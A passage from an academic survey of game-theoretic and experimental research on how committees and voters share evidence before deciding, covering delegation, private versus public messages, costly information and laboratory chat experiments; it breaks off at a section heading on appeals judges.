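A similar problem arises when the members agree with each other but not with the person who hears their reports. In a non-binding shareholder vote, for example, the shareholders approve or reject a proposal, and the manager sees the tally and then decides. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (Chen, 2025) reviews a result by Levit and Malenko and by Battaglini. Suppose the shareholders gain 1 from a good proposal, the manager gains t > 1, and both lose 1 from a bad one. They would all agree on what to do if they knew whether the proposal was good. When they are uncertain, the shareholders want it to go ahead if the probability that it is good is above 1/2, and the manager wants it to go ahead if that probability is above 1/(1+t), which is lower.

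Suppose the shareholders' signals have precision 0.7, and let L be the odds that the proposal is good when one more approval would change the manager's mind. A shareholder with a favorable signal must be willing to approve, so L × 7/3 must be at least 1. The manager must be unwilling to go ahead if that shareholder rejects the proposal. If a rejection reveals an unfavorable signal, L × 3/7 must therefore be less than 1/t. Both conditions can hold only if t is less than (7/3)², or about 5.4.

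Below this threshold, a large group of shareholders can vote almost honestly in equilibrium, and the manager then learns the truth. Above it, babbling is the only equilibrium, however many shareholders there are. This failure is worse than the one facing voters with common values, because those voters always have a better equilibrium available.

Chen then adds a third possibility, a mediocre proposal that the manager wants and the shareholders don't. Suppose many shareholders vote informatively. The manager will go ahead unless the tally suggests the proposal is bad, so one more approval matters only when the proposal is almost certainly bad or mediocre. Shareholders don't want it in either case, so they would all vote against it. In any equilibrium with many shareholders, each vote must therefore carry almost no information.

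If the manager learns almost nothing from a rejection, the second condition becomes L < 1/t, and the threshold for t falls from about 5.4 to 7/3. When t is 4, for example, the manager wants to go ahead if the proposal is more than 20% likely to be good. A large group of shareholders can then tell the manager the truth if mediocre proposals are impossible, but if there is any chance of one, the manager can learn nothing from a large enough group. When t is below 7/3, the manager still learns something if mediocre proposals are rare enough, but never the whole truth, even from an unlimited number of shareholders.

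These results assume that the manager does whatever seems best after seeing the tally. Someone who can commit to a rule in advance may do better. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two advisers each see a number that is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. If a project goes ahead, the decision-maker gains the sum of the two numbers and the advisers gain that sum plus 3, so they always want it. A single adviser who saw both numbers would have no reason to be honest. But with two advisers, the decision-maker can promise to accept the project if the reported sum is 0, reject it if the sum is negative, and accept it only a third of the time if the sum is 1 or 2.

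Exaggerating is now risky because a positive sum makes acceptance less likely exactly when the project is most valuable. Both advisers are willing to be honest, and the decision-maker gains 4/27 on average instead of nothing. The rule works only because the advisers care how good the project is. A partisan who valued acceptance equally in every state would still exaggerate.

A person in charge who can commit to a rule may also think it wise to stop the members from conferring. *Should straw polls be banned?* (Ali and Bohren, 2019) considers a dean who appoints a committee to decide whether to hire a candidate. The members agree with each other but need less persuading to hire than the dean does. If they can talk, they share their signals and then vote together for what they want.

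Ali and Bohren found that the dean gains nothing from banning talk if she can choose the size of the committee and the number of votes required, and if the members play the equilibrium they like best. In their best equilibrium without talk, some members vote on their signals and the rest always vote the same way. The dean could get the same result by appointing only those who use their signals and requiring a number of votes at which talk wouldn't change their decision.

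The dean can gain from a ban if either condition fails. In one example, three experts with signals of precision 0.7 are available. The members want to hire if the candidate is more than 65% likely to be good, and the dean if the probability is more than 80%. With the dean's threshold used to weigh the two kinds of mistake, her average losses are:

| Arrangement | Dean's loss |
|---|---|
| Three members, talk allowed | 0.108 |
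| Never hire anyone | 0.100 |
| Two members, talk allowed | 0.087 |
| Three members, no talk, unanimity, members' favorite equilibrium | 0.087 |
| Three members, no talk, unanimity, dean's favorite equilibrium | 0.079 |

If the rules require a committee of three, a ban on talking lowers the dean's loss from 0.108 to 0.087. One member then always votes to hire, and the other two vote according to their signals. If the dean can choose the committee's size, she can get the same result from two members who talk freely. She does better only in the equilibrium in the last row, where members with unfavorable signals vote to hire 6.5% of the time, but the members would all prefer the equilibrium in the row above. A dean who can give members different powers, such as a veto for one of them, may also gain from a ban.

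### Delegating when anyone might be a partisan

Delegation is also risky when voters don't know each other's goals, because they may delegate to a partisan. Dhillon and colleagues nevertheless prove (Theorem 1) that the best equilibrium with delegation is at least as good as the best one without it, for any number of voters and any probabilities of the voter types.

The proof replaces each partisan with someone who shares the common goal but can only vote for the partisan's side. Partisans would vote for their side anyway, since any other vote is weakly dominated, so this doesn't change anybody's behavior. All the players now have the same payoff, so by McLennan's argument the best combination of strategies is an equilibrium. Delegation keeps every strategy available in direct voting, and adding options can't make the best combination worse.

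Delegation can also be strictly better than abstention. In an example from Dhillon and colleagues, voter 1 is a partisan of A or of B with equal probability. Voters 2 and 3 each know the state with probability 40%, know nothing with probability 40%, are partisans of A with probability 10%, and are partisans of B with probability 10%. (These figures are one case of their general example.) If uninformed voters abstain, the group is right 70% of the time. If voters 2 and 3 each delegate to the other when uninformed, the group is right 78% of the time.

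The gain comes from cases where only one of the two is informed. The informed voter then has two ballots and can defeat a partisan who supports the wrong side, instead of only forcing a tie. No voting rule that gives everyone equal power can achieve this, even one that allows fractional votes, because the partisan can always match the informed voter.

In this example one delegated vote in five goes to a partisan. These votes do no harm on average, because the partisan is as likely to favor the right side as the wrong one and the uninformed voter had nothing to contribute. Delegating is riskier for voters who have some evidence of their own. In the committee of three, if the expert is a partisan with probability z, equally likely to favor A or B, the expert's ballot is right with probability 0.8 − 0.3z. If z is 20%, delegating to the expert makes the committee right 74% of the time, compared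 with 71.5% if everyone votes sincerely. If z is 50%, delegation gives 65% and sincere voting 67.2%. The two are equal when z is about 36%.

Voters who know z can choose not to delegate when it is too high, so the best equilibrium doesn't get worse. Voters who wrongly trust the expert lose as much by believing the expert's report as by delegating their votes.

A guarantee similar to Theorem 1 holds for talk, because adding talk never removes an equilibrium outcome. But the proof of Theorem 1 can't be used to find the best equilibrium with talk. It relies on partisans having an obvious way to vote, and they have no equally obvious message to send. An A-partisan gains by reporting "a" only if listeners take "a" as evidence for a, so the others have to predict the partisan's message as well as the expert's.

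## When messages are private, incomplete or costly

Voters who share a goal can also lose evidence because they don't all hear the same discussion. Much political advice passes privately between friends, relatives and colleagues. In *The Swing Voter's Curse in Social Networks*, Buechel and Mechtenberg (2019) cite a finding that about 30% of Americans often or sometimes advise people they know on how to vote. They study how such private recommendations affect a common-value vote.

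In their basic model, several experts have equally precise signals and the other voters have none. Each non-expert can hear from at most one expert. An expert can recommend A or B to the non-experts in their audience, or say nothing. Everyone then votes or abstains.

In a group of five experts with precision 0.6 and four non-experts, the efficient decision follows the majority of the experts' signals and is right 68.3% of the time. Suppose the experts recommend what their signals suggest and each non-expert follows the recommendation of one expert. Each non-expert then gives that expert an extra vote, much as delegating would, so the result depends on which experts the non-experts hear from.

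| Audiences of the five experts | Group is right if everyone follows | Is following an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 68.3% | Yes |
| 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 67.1% | Yes |
| 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 60.0% | No |

In the last row, which Buechel and Mechtenberg call the star, one expert controls five of the nine votes and decides alone. A follower's ballot matters only if the other four experts all disagree with the central one, who is then right only 23% of the time. A follower who takes this into account won't follow the advice. Abstaining would raise the group's accuracy to 61.8%, and voting against the advice would raise it to 63.6%. The central expert could also restore the efficient outcome by saying nothing.

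In the middle row, the two experts with audiences together control six votes. If they disagree, their votes cancel and the other three experts decide by majority, which is efficient. If they agree, they win even when the other three all have contrary signals, and in that case the two are right only 40% of the time.

Nobody can correct this alone. When the two experts agree, no single ballot can change the result, and when they disagree, every ballot helps the better-supported side. If one follower abstained, accuracy would fall from 67.1% to 65.4%. If one expert kept quiet, it would fall to 63.6%, because the other would then have too much influence. Accuracy would reach 68.3% only if both experts kept quiet.

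The loss can persist in large groups. Suppose we keep adding two followers to each of the two audiences, along with two experts who have no audience. Following remains an equilibrium, but the group is always wrong when both well-connected experts are wrong, which happens 16% of the time. The group's accuracy therefore never exceeds 84%, while that of the experts voting alone approaches 100%.

Buechel and Mechtenberg prove that following the experts is efficient exactly when every majority of the experts, together with their followers, casts a majority of the votes. If the experts differ in precision, the size of each expert's audience should match that expert's optimal weight. The star network would be efficient if the central expert had precision 0.9 and the others 0.6, because the central expert should then decide alone.

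Each of these networks also has an efficient equilibrium in which the experts vote and the non-experts abstain, so private recommendations do harm only if voters end up following them instead.

### What people did with recommendations

Buechel and Mechtenberg tested this with 189 students at the University of Hamburg. The groups had five experts and four non-experts, with the same precision of 0.6, and each student played ten rounds in each of four networks. The experimenters drew three rounds at random and paid students €5 for each correct group decision in those rounds.

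| | No links | Audiences 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | Audiences 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts with an audience who passed on their signal | – | 80% | 72% | 61% |
| Non-experts who followed a recommendation | – | 80% | 73% | 52% |
| Groups in which at most one person departed from following | – | 35% | 28% | 14% |
| Groups in which at most one person departed from leaving it to the experts | 41% | 2% | 6% | 12% |
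| Decisions that matched the majority of signals | 74.3% | 77.6% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

Students responded to the network in the right direction, but not strongly enough. In the star, they still followed about half of the recommendations. With audiences of two, following recommendations and leaving the decision to the experts are both equilibria, but groups came close to following, the inefficient one, far more often.

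The star was modestly less accurate, with expected accuracy of about 61%, compared with 64% in the other networks. Its difference from the network without links was significant only at the 10% level, and only after Buechel and Mechtenberg controlled for the signals participants drew. Students also learned to abstain more often as non-experts in the star, doing so 37% of the time in the first half of the session and 56% in the second.

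Some participants may have misunderstood what a large audience means. In a questionnaire, 26% agreed that a sender with more receivers deserved to be followed more. A large audience doesn't make the sender's signal more accurate, and it makes each follower's ballot more likely to add to an error.

### Public and private messages

This problem disappears if everyone hears every report, because all the voters then weigh the same evidence. Truthful talk is then efficient, as in the committee of three. Public messages also have an advantage when the speaker's interests differ from the listeners'.

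Suppose a chair wants to launch a project that will suit one of two departments, and only the chair knows which. Each department's head gains 1 if the project suits their department and loses 2 otherwise, and the project needs one of their two votes. Without further information, each head expects to lose 0.5 and votes no. If the chair speaks to each head privately, the chair will tell both that the project suits their department, so neither has a reason to believe it. If the chair must name one department in front of both heads, naming either one wins one vote and loses the other. The chair therefore gains nothing by lying, and the head of the named department can safely vote yes.

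In *Going Public*, Du, Li and Xu (2026) prove a general version for a proposer who needs a given number of approvals. A proposer who wants a project to go ahead will send each listener the most persuasive message, so listeners learn nothing from private messages except that there is a proposal. Any outcome possible with private messages is therefore also possible with public ones. When payoffs are linear in the state, public messages can be strictly better for the proposer only if two listeners would each support the proposer in some states but never in the same ones.

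Voters with a common goal have no reason to tell different people different things. Their difficulty is getting the evidence to the right people before the decision.

### Ending the discussion too early

Mathis, Puca and Sepe (2021), in *Deliberative Institutions and Optimality*, look for conditions under which a group can always do this, whatever its voting rule and whatever its members know. They assume that the members would agree on the best decision if they had all the information, and they find two conditions:

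- *Consensual extension*: the discussion can continue for as long as everyone wants it to.
- *Freedom of reach*: each member can get information to every other member, directly or through others, as often as necessary.

If both hold, some equilibrium always produces the efficient decision. If either fails, there are situations in which no behavior can guarantee it.

Their example of the first condition has two jurors who must agree on a verdict. Guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, and both jurors want to convict only if guilt is more than two-thirds likely. Each has one of three kinds of evidence:

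| Evidence | How often if guilty | How often if innocent | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 17% | 70% | 20% |
| Middling | 38% | 25% | 60% |
| Strong | 45% | 5% | 90% |

Suppose both jurors have middling evidence and vote before talking. Each thinks guilt is 60% likely, so both vote to acquit, and if agreement ends the case, the defendant goes free. But two pieces of middling evidence together make guilt 70% likely, so the jurors would have convicted if they had talked first.

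When two jurors with middling evidence both vote to acquit, seeing each other's vote doesn't alert them to the mistake. Each can infer only that the other's evidence is weak or middling, which lowers their estimate of the probability of guilt to 47% and makes them more confident in the wrong verdict.

Jurors whose first votes differ don't have this problem. If one has weak evidence and the other strong, they disagree, keep talking and discover that guilt is 69% likely. Two jurors with middling evidence could also keep the discussion going by arranging for one to vote guilty and the other not guilty in the first round, whatever their evidence. This doesn't work under a rule that produces a verdict even when they disagree. In that case, they need the right to keep talking after they have agreed on a verdict.

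Mathis and colleagues note that discussion in the United Nations Security Council stops once the members reach a unanimous consensus on a resolution.

### Evidence that only some people understand

The freedom to choose whom to report to matters most when some knowledge can't simply be passed on. In another example from Mathis and colleagues, three people have to find a length in a triangle. The first knows the length of one side, the second knows the length of another, and the third knows an angle and is the only one who understands trigonometry. If the first and third report to the second, the second has all the numbers but can't do the calculation. If the first reports to the third instead, the third can work out the answer. Mathis and colleagues point to the Brazilian Supreme Court, whose judges read out opinions written beforehand and can't respond to each other's.

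A shortage of time can make someone lie to a colleague who has the same goal. In the third example, an analyst receives one of three reports about an unknown state, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. All three are in Chinese, which the decision-maker can't read, but the third also exists in English. The first report makes state 1 very unlikely, the second makes it 57% likely, and the third makes it almost certain. The decision-maker also has a signal with precision 0.7. A translator could explain the reports, but there is time for only one round of messages.

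Suppose the analyst has the second report. If the analyst passes it on, the decision-maker can't tell whether it is the first or the second. Because it might be the first, they choose 0 whatever their own signal and are right 43% of the time. If the analyst pretends to have the third report, the decision-maker always chooses 1 and is right 57% of the time. With a second round, the translator could explain the report, and the decision-maker would follow their own signal and be right 70% of the time.

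Telling only some people can also be worse than telling nobody. In a fourth example, two decision-makers each choose one of two actions, and their payoffs depend on both choices. They would agree on the best pair of actions if they knew everything. Without advice, their expected payoffs are 1.25 and 0.625. If an informed adviser speaks privately to the first, the second can no longer predict what the first will do and switches to a safer action, which lowers their expected payoffs to 1.125 and 0.55. If a different adviser speaks privately to the second, both do better than with no advice, with expected payoffs of 1.375 and 0.92.

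This loss depends on their payoffs differing when they don't reach the best outcome. If their payoffs were always equal, McLennan's argument would apply, and an additional message could never make their best equilibrium worse.

### When a discussion over-counts some of the evidence

So far, voters have chosen their messages and ballots strategically. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, drop that assumption. In their model, people vote for whichever option their evidence supports and abstain if it is evenly balanced. Each piece of evidence reaches each person with some probability. In discussion, people manage to share each piece they hold with some probability, and each listener absorbs a shared piece with some probability.

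They identify three ways a vote can misuse evidence. Suppose voter 1 holds evidence X, voter 2 holds X and Y, and voter 3 holds Z.

- The vote over-counts widespread evidence, because X influences two ballots while Y and Z influence one each.
- It ignores differences in how much people know, because voter 2 has more evidence than the others but only one ballot.
- It misses evidence that has to be combined. If X and Z mean little separately but a lot together, nobody has both.

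Suppose, for example, that voters want to accept a candidate only if the candidate is a moderate. One voter has evidence that the candidate is far left, and another has evidence that the candidate is far right. Each would reject the candidate based on their own evidence, but the combined evidence suggests a moderate.

Discussion can reduce all three failures. Without it, a very large group makes full use of five pieces of evidence if each member has more than an 87% chance of holding each piece, since more than half of the members then hold all five. With discussion, members can pick up evidence they lacked at the start, so it is enough that they rarely miss a piece both at the start and during discussion. If they start with each piece only 20% of the time but absorb 85% of what they hear, a large group that keeps sharing will come to use all the evidence. It may still be wrong, because the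 evidence can mislead.

Dietrich and Spiekermann then simulated discussions, mostly among nine people with five pieces of evidence, and found four situations in which talking made the majority less accurate:

- Members' evidence doesn't overlap.
- Members share very little but absorb very well.
- Some evidence is much easier to share than the rest.
- Some evidence is much easier to absorb than the rest.

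In each case the discussion spread some evidence much further than the rest, which can make the vote less accurate. Suppose nine voters each have an independent signal with precision 0.6. Without discussion, a sincere majority is right 73.3% of the time. Now suppose one voter announces their signal and the others take it into account. A listener whose signal agrees votes for that side, while one whose signal disagrees has one signal on each side and abstains. The speaker's side always wins, so the group is right only 60% of the time.

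| Voters who announce their signals | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% |
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 70.1% |
| 3 | 64.8% |
| 5 | 68.3% |
| 7 | 71.0% |
| 9 | 73.3% |

Because the signals are equally precise, discussion can't improve on a sincere vote, and it can make the result worse if the vote is held before everyone has spoken. Voters who considered when their ballots would be decisive could avoid this by ignoring the announcements.

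Over-counting also tends to reinforce itself. Somebody is more likely to mention evidence that many people already have, so it reaches still more people. By contrast, discussion usually reduces differences in how much people know.

Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend discussions in which everyone contributes substantially and no evidence has an advantage, though some people may speak more than others. They conjecture that such discussion helps, and their simulations support this, but they haven't proved it.

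### Who gathers the evidence

All of these models assume that people get their evidence without spending money or effort. If collecting evidence takes either, pooling it well can leave members with less reason to collect any.

Consider a committee of nine in which each member can buy a signal with precision 0.7 at a cost of 0.05. A correct decision is worth 1 to each member, and they share everything they learn. One signal makes the committee right 70% of the time. A second adds nothing, because it either agrees with the first or leaves a tie. Three signals make it right 78.4% of the time, five 83.7%, seven 87.4% and nine 90.1%.

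The group would do best if all nine members bought a signal, because all nine benefit from a better decision. But each member compares the cost with only their own benefit. If seven members are buying signals, one can drop out while the other six continue, saving 0.05 and losing only 0.037. At most five members buy signals in equilibrium. Banning discussion wouldn't solve this, because if members without signals abstained, voting would use all the evidence just as well as discussion does.

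The committee can also settle on one or three members buying a signal. If only one buys, nobody else wants to, because a second signal is useless without a third. One member's evidence can therefore make another's more valuable. In *On Political Information and Culture*, Heese finds the same possibility in large elections, where voters may learn more because others do.

In a laboratory experiment, Bhattacharya, Duffy and Kim (2016) tested how much people rely on others' evidence, varying group size and the cost and precision of signals. Their theory predicted behavior well when signals were precise, but people relied on others much less than it predicted when signals were imprecise.

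Talk can also encourage someone to become an expert. Suppose all three committee members start with precision 0.6, and one of them can pay to raise theirs to 0.8. That would increase the group's accuracy from 64.8% to 74.4% if they vote sincerely without talking, and to 80% if they talk. But talking also makes the other two members' signals worthless, so they would no longer pay for them. Domènech-Gironell, Lorecchio and Tejada, in *Information Acquisition in Deliberative Democracies*, find that public discussion in an electorate with common values can lead voters to rely on others' research, but can also encourage informed experts to emerge. They conclude that, on balance, discussion may make decisions more accurate.

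A group might instead change how it collects reports. *Information acquisition in committees* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2008) studies a designer who chooses the size of a committee and the rule that turns its members' reports into a decision. *Optimal voting schemes with costly information acquisition* (Gershkov and Szentes, 2009) finds that the best arrangement is to ask members for evidence one at a time, in random order, without telling them their place in the order or what others have reported.

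Suppose three members can each buy a signal with precision 0.7, now at a cost of 0.1. If they all decide at once, a third signal is worth only 0.084 to its buyer, so only one member buys and the group is right 70% of the time. Suppose instead that a chair asks them in turn and stops once two reports agree. The chair asks the third member only if the first two disagree, and the third signal then raises the group's chance of being right from 50% to 70%. A member who knew they were first would refuse to pay, because their signal is worth only 0.084. But a member who doesn't know their place must allow for the chance of being third, which raises the expected value of a signal to 0.104. All three are willing to buy when asked, so the group is right 78.4% of the time.

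The scheme works only if the members don't talk to each other. A member who learned they were the first to report would no longer acquire a signal.

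## What groups do when they can talk before voting

A group that talks before a vote might reach the efficient equilibrium, a babbling one, or something in between. We can't tell which from theory alone, so researchers have tested groups in laboratory experiments.

Most of these experiments use the same game. A computer picks one of two jars at random. The red jar holds seven red balls and three blue ones, and the blue jar holds three red and seven blue. Each member privately draws a ball and puts it back, which gives everyone an independent signal of precision 0.7. The group then votes on which jar it has, and the experimenter pays each member according to the result.

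### Straw polls

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, ran the game with groups of three and six, under majority rule and unanimity, with and without a straw poll. Without the poll, many subjects under unanimity voted for the equivalent of conviction although their own signal pointed to innocence. This roughly matches Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory, which predicts that when signals are correct 70% of the time, jurors with innocent signals vote to convict 31% of the time in a jury of three and 65% of the time in a jury of six.

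A straw poll should have made this kind of reasoning unnecessary, because all members of a group had the same payoffs. Honest reports followed by a vote for the likelier jar were therefore an equilibrium. Only 5% of the reports were lies, according to *Communication and voting in heterogeneous committees* (Le Quement and Marcin, 2017). But listeners were skeptical of what others told them, and the poll improved decisions only modestly.

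Lies this rare hardly justify skepticism. If 5% of reports are false, a report has precision 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68, almost as high as a signal's 0.7. For a member with a red signal who hears two reports of blue, the odds are then almost 2 to 1 in favor of blue. The member should vote blue unless more than about 24% of reports are false.

### Free conversation

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, let subjects chat freely, whereas a straw poll allows each person only one word. The 549 subjects decided in groups of nine, using signals that were 70% accurate. A decision required five, seven or nine votes, depending on the treatment. Preferences followed one of three distributions, ranging from common to conflicting interests. When members' preferences differed, each knew only their own.

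Talking could make groups of nine much more accurate. The next table gives the theoretical accuracy of nine voters who consider both mistakes equally bad, with the no-talk figures taken from the symmetric equilibrium.

| Votes needed to convict | Right without talk | Right with pooled signals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| 7 | 80.6% | 90.1% |
| 9 | 66.0% | 90.1% |

Without chat, the voting rules in the experiment produced significantly different outcomes, in the directions theory implies. With chat, the differences between the rules shrank significantly and efficiency rose under all of them. Subjects wrote to the whole group, consistently revealed their signals, and usually chose the option the messages favored. The conversations also followed a regular order that nobody had imposed.

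Gerardi and Yariv's equivalence theorem allows very bad outcomes as well as good ones, but Goeree and Yariv's subjects mostly settled on sharing their signals and following the majority. Their behavior is much stronger evidence than the theorem that talking is useful.

Chat may have worked so much better than the straw poll because subjects in a chat can say what they intend to do, and so agree on a vote as well as on the evidence. Chatting may also make people care more about each other's payoffs. The two experiments differed in other ways too. Under unanimity, pooling signals raises accuracy by about 10 points for a jury of three and 24 points for a jury of nine, so the larger groups had more to gain from any kind of talk. Goeree and Yariv's subjects also didn't know each other's preferences, and Austen-Smith and Feddersen showed that this uncertainty can itself make honesty the better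 choice.

### When members know that they disagree

Le Quement and Marcin removed both features that might have encouraged honesty by going back to a straw poll and telling everyone each member's preferences.

In Le Quement and Marcin's experiment, groups of three decided by majority. A "red type" earned 160 points if the group correctly chose red, 40 if it correctly chose blue, and 10 if it was wrong. Blue types had the opposite payoffs. A red type wants to choose red whenever red is more than one-sixth likely. After three signals, it therefore wants red unless all three are blue, while a blue type wants blue unless all three are red. The types disagree whenever the signals are mixed, which happens 63% of the time, so Coughlan's condition for honest reporting fails. Le Quement and Marcin predict a babbling equilibrium for these groups.

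Suppose a red type draws a blue signal and expects the other two to report honestly and vote with the majority of reports. The red type's report matters only when the other two have drawn different colors, which happens 42% of the time. In that case, an honest report leads the group to choose blue, which is worth 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31 points to the red type, while a lie leads it to choose red, which is worth 0.3 × 160 + 0.7 × 10 = 55 points.

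In the experiment, 384 students at the University of Bonn each played 20 rounds. Lying was rare, and Le Quement and Marcin found no evidence of babbling. To find out why, they also ran versions in which the three signals were public, so nobody could lie, and versions in which all three members had the same preferences. No single account of behavior fit the results. Selfish, strategic subjects would have babbled. Subjects who cared about the group's total payoff would have adjusted their votes to its mix of types in a particular way, but the students didn't. If everyone had naively followed the majority of signals, red and blue types would have used the same rule, but they used different ones.

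A mixture of two kinds of subjects fits the data better. About 82% always told the truth. They used the voting rule that was best for their own type in only 24% of cases and otherwise followed the majority of announced signals. The other 18% consistently lied when their signal went against their preferred color, and used their own best rule 60% of the time. Le Quement and Marcin interpret this as a difference in depth of reasoning. In a level-k model, level-0 players follow a simple habit, here honesty and majority voting, and level-1 players do what is best for them assuming everyone else is at level 0.

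With so few liars, reports remain useful. If 18% of red types say "red" regardless of what they drew, a report of "red" from a red type multiplies the odds on red by 1.8, compared with 2.3 if everyone were honest. A report of "blue" from a red type is as informative as it would be if everyone were honest, because red types have no reason to say "blue" falsely.

This couldn't be an equilibrium, since the other 82% could also have gained by lying, though not by much. Lying was worth 24 points in 42% of the rounds with an unwelcome signal, or about 10 points per such signal. Subjects got a euro for every 150 points, so a whole session of well-chosen lies would have added about 67 cents to average earnings of €10.50. Subjects also had little chance to learn that others were lying, because after each round they saw the votes and the true jar but not the other members' signals. The experiment shows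 that people don't automatically lie when they would gain from it, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do for higher stakes.

### When voting with the group costs money

In Le Quement and Marcin's game, a selfish member had a reason to lie but could vote as they liked. Breitmoser and Valasek (2023), in *Why Do Committees Work?*, also gave people a reason to vote differently from the group.

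Each of three members received a signal of precision 0.6, sent a message, "red" or "blue", and then voted. Each earned 40 points if the group chose the right color, and 10 more for voting red, whatever the group decided. In a second version the amounts were 35 and 15. The bonus represents the satisfaction of voting for a side one likes.

Suppose that everyone reports honestly and all three members vote for the color with more messages. If that color is blue, all three vote blue, so any one member can switch to red and collect the bonus without changing the decision. This therefore can't be an equilibrium under majority rule. With the small bonus, members with blue signals say "red" 56% of the time in the best symmetric equilibrium. With the large bonus, the best symmetric equilibrium is babbling, and everybody then votes red.

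The subjects chose the right color much more often than that. They mostly told the truth, expected the others to do the same, and tended to vote with the majority of messages, even in the version where the theory implied babbling.

Better decisions didn't necessarily earn group members more points. If all three always voted with the majority of honest messages, the group would be right 64.8% of the time, and in the large-bonus version each member would average 30.2 points. If they all ignored the messages and voted red, the group would be right half the time, but each member would average 32.5 points.

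Breitmoser and Valasek compared several explanations. A dislike of lying could explain honest messages but not why subjects gave up the bonus, since voting red isn't a lie. Shallow, level-k reasoning would have led subjects to misjudge how honest the others were, but their expectations were about right. Overreaction, the tendency to treat new evidence as stronger than it is, fits best. Someone who overestimates what a signal shows will also overestimate how much it matters to pass it on and vote accordingly. An equilibrium model with random errors accounted for about 40% of observed behavior, and adding overreaction raised this to 87%.

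This disagrees with Le Quement and Marcin's account, and the two designs differ too much to show which is right. But the finding about expectations is relevant to Dhillon and colleagues' objection that rationality alone doesn't give voters the beliefs that truthful talk requires, because Breitmoser and Valasek's subjects had those beliefs anyway.

### When talking costs money

Group members may not think conversation is worth the time. Puca, Saral and Sepe (2023), in *The Value of Consensus*, let groups of five decide whether to talk. Each member earned 100 points for a correct decision. Talking was free, or cost each member 20 or 60 points a minute. In later rounds, one randomly chosen member was an expert, who drew three balls at once instead of one.

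There were three voting rules, which also governed the conversation:

- Under majority, three votes decided, and three members had to want a conversation for it to begin.
- Under veto unanimity, the group chose red only if all five voted for it and otherwise chose blue. All five had to want to talk.
- Under consensus unanimity, all five had to agree on either color, or the group made no decision and earned 1 point each. One member could start a conversation.

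The theoretical value of talk is the increase in a member's expected payoff from pooling the signals before the vote.

| | Majority | Veto | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No expert** | | | |
| Value of talk, in points | 0 | 17.0 | 66.1 |
| Groups that talked, free | 100% | 90.0% | 100% |
| Groups that talked, low cost | 48.5% | 33.3% | 99.0% |
| Groups that talked, high cost | 52.8% | 7.1% | 100% |
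| **With an expert** | | | |
| Value of talk, in points | 1.9 | 19.2 | 68.3 |
| Groups that talked, free | 100% | 98.9% | 100% |
| Groups that talked, low cost | 80.2% | 48.8% | 100% |
| Groups that talked, high cost | 81.8% | 21.5% | 100% |

The values under consensus are large because five people with separate signals would rarely agree without talking. Their signals all match only 17% of the time.

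Without an expert, an ordinary majority vote already makes the best use of five equally good signals, so talk is worth nothing, yet about half of the groups paid for it. Adding an expert makes talk worth a little. If the expert draws three balls of the same color, the odds are 35 to 1 in favor of that color, which is worth 4.2 ordinary signals and outweighs the other four members together. A two-to-one draw is worth only 1.3. The majority therefore misweighs the evidence only if the expert draws three of one color and at least three of the others draw the opposite color, which happens 3% of the time. At the low price, any conversation of more than six seconds costs more than talk is worth, but four groups in five paid for one.

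Groups with a veto rule did the opposite. Most went without talk when it cost money, even though it was worth 17 to 19 points to them. The rule for starting a conversation explains much of this. Assuming members chose independently, if 33% of groups talked, about 80% of individuals wanted to, and if 7% of groups talked, about 59% did.

When talk was free, the voting rule again made little difference. Majority and consensus groups decided about equally well, and veto groups slightly worse. When talk cost money, veto groups did worst. Consensus groups avoided wrong decisions most often, and when they reached a decision, they were also more accurate than majority groups. But once the price of talking is subtracted, their members weren't necessarily better off.

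An earlier draft, *The Value of Consensus* (2022), sorts the chat by content. About 34% of it pooled information and 29% coordinated the vote. When talk cost money, coordination took up 61% of the chat in consensus groups, 22% in majority groups and 15% in veto groups. This supports the idea that conversation lets groups coordinate in a way a straw poll doesn't, because people can't use a poll to say "let's all vote red".

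### Questions about the real world

In the jar game, the experimenter makes the signals independent and right more often than wrong. Burdea and Woon (2025), in *Getting it right*, replaced the jars with 32 real statements, half of them true. Some were about history or the economy, and the others were claims by politicians that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated clearly true or clearly false. In 2019, 250 students at the University of Pittsburgh voted on them in groups of five, each earning a dollar if the majority was right. Some groups could first chat for up to three minutes.

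Overall, chat raised the share of correct group decisions from 53.1% to 59.7%. The effect depended on how difficult the statement was. Burdea and Woon classed a statement as easy if more than 60% of participants leaned toward the correct answer before the vote, and as hard if fewer than 40% did.

| | Individual votes, no chat | Group decisions, no chat | Individual votes, chat | Group decisions, chat |
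|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 77% | 92% | 81% | 83% |
| Medium | 52% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| Hard | 33% | 22% | 44% | 44% |

Chat made individual votes more accurate at every level of difficulty, but it made groups less accurate on the easy statements. Without chat, members were right 77% of the time and group majorities 92% of the time, which is what five independent voters of that accuracy would achieve. With chat, members were right 81% of the time. Majorities would have reached 95% if the votes had been independent, but the groups reached only 83%, hardly better than a single member.

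At each level of difficulty, the groups that chatted were about as accurate as their individual members, as happens when everyone in a group votes the same way. On easy statements, voting the same way removed the advantage of having five separate opinions, and the small improvement in each opinion didn't make up for it. On hard statements, separate opinions were a disadvantage because most of them were wrong and a majority vote amplified the error. Talking helped there by correcting some members and by stopping the others from outvoting them.

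Honest Bayesian voters couldn't lose accuracy in this way, because they would notice when several people were repeating the same point. Burdea and Woon's groups would have done better on easy statements if they had ignored the conversation. But it is hard to see how they could have known which statements were easy, since a hard question is by definition one on which most of the group believes the wrong answer.

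The split by difficulty was exploratory. The gain on hard statements was statistically significant only for politicians' claims, and the loss on easy statements was significant only for facts. Burdea and Woon attribute this to the uneven mix of statements, since most of the hard ones were facts and most of the easy ones were claims.

### Judges on appeal

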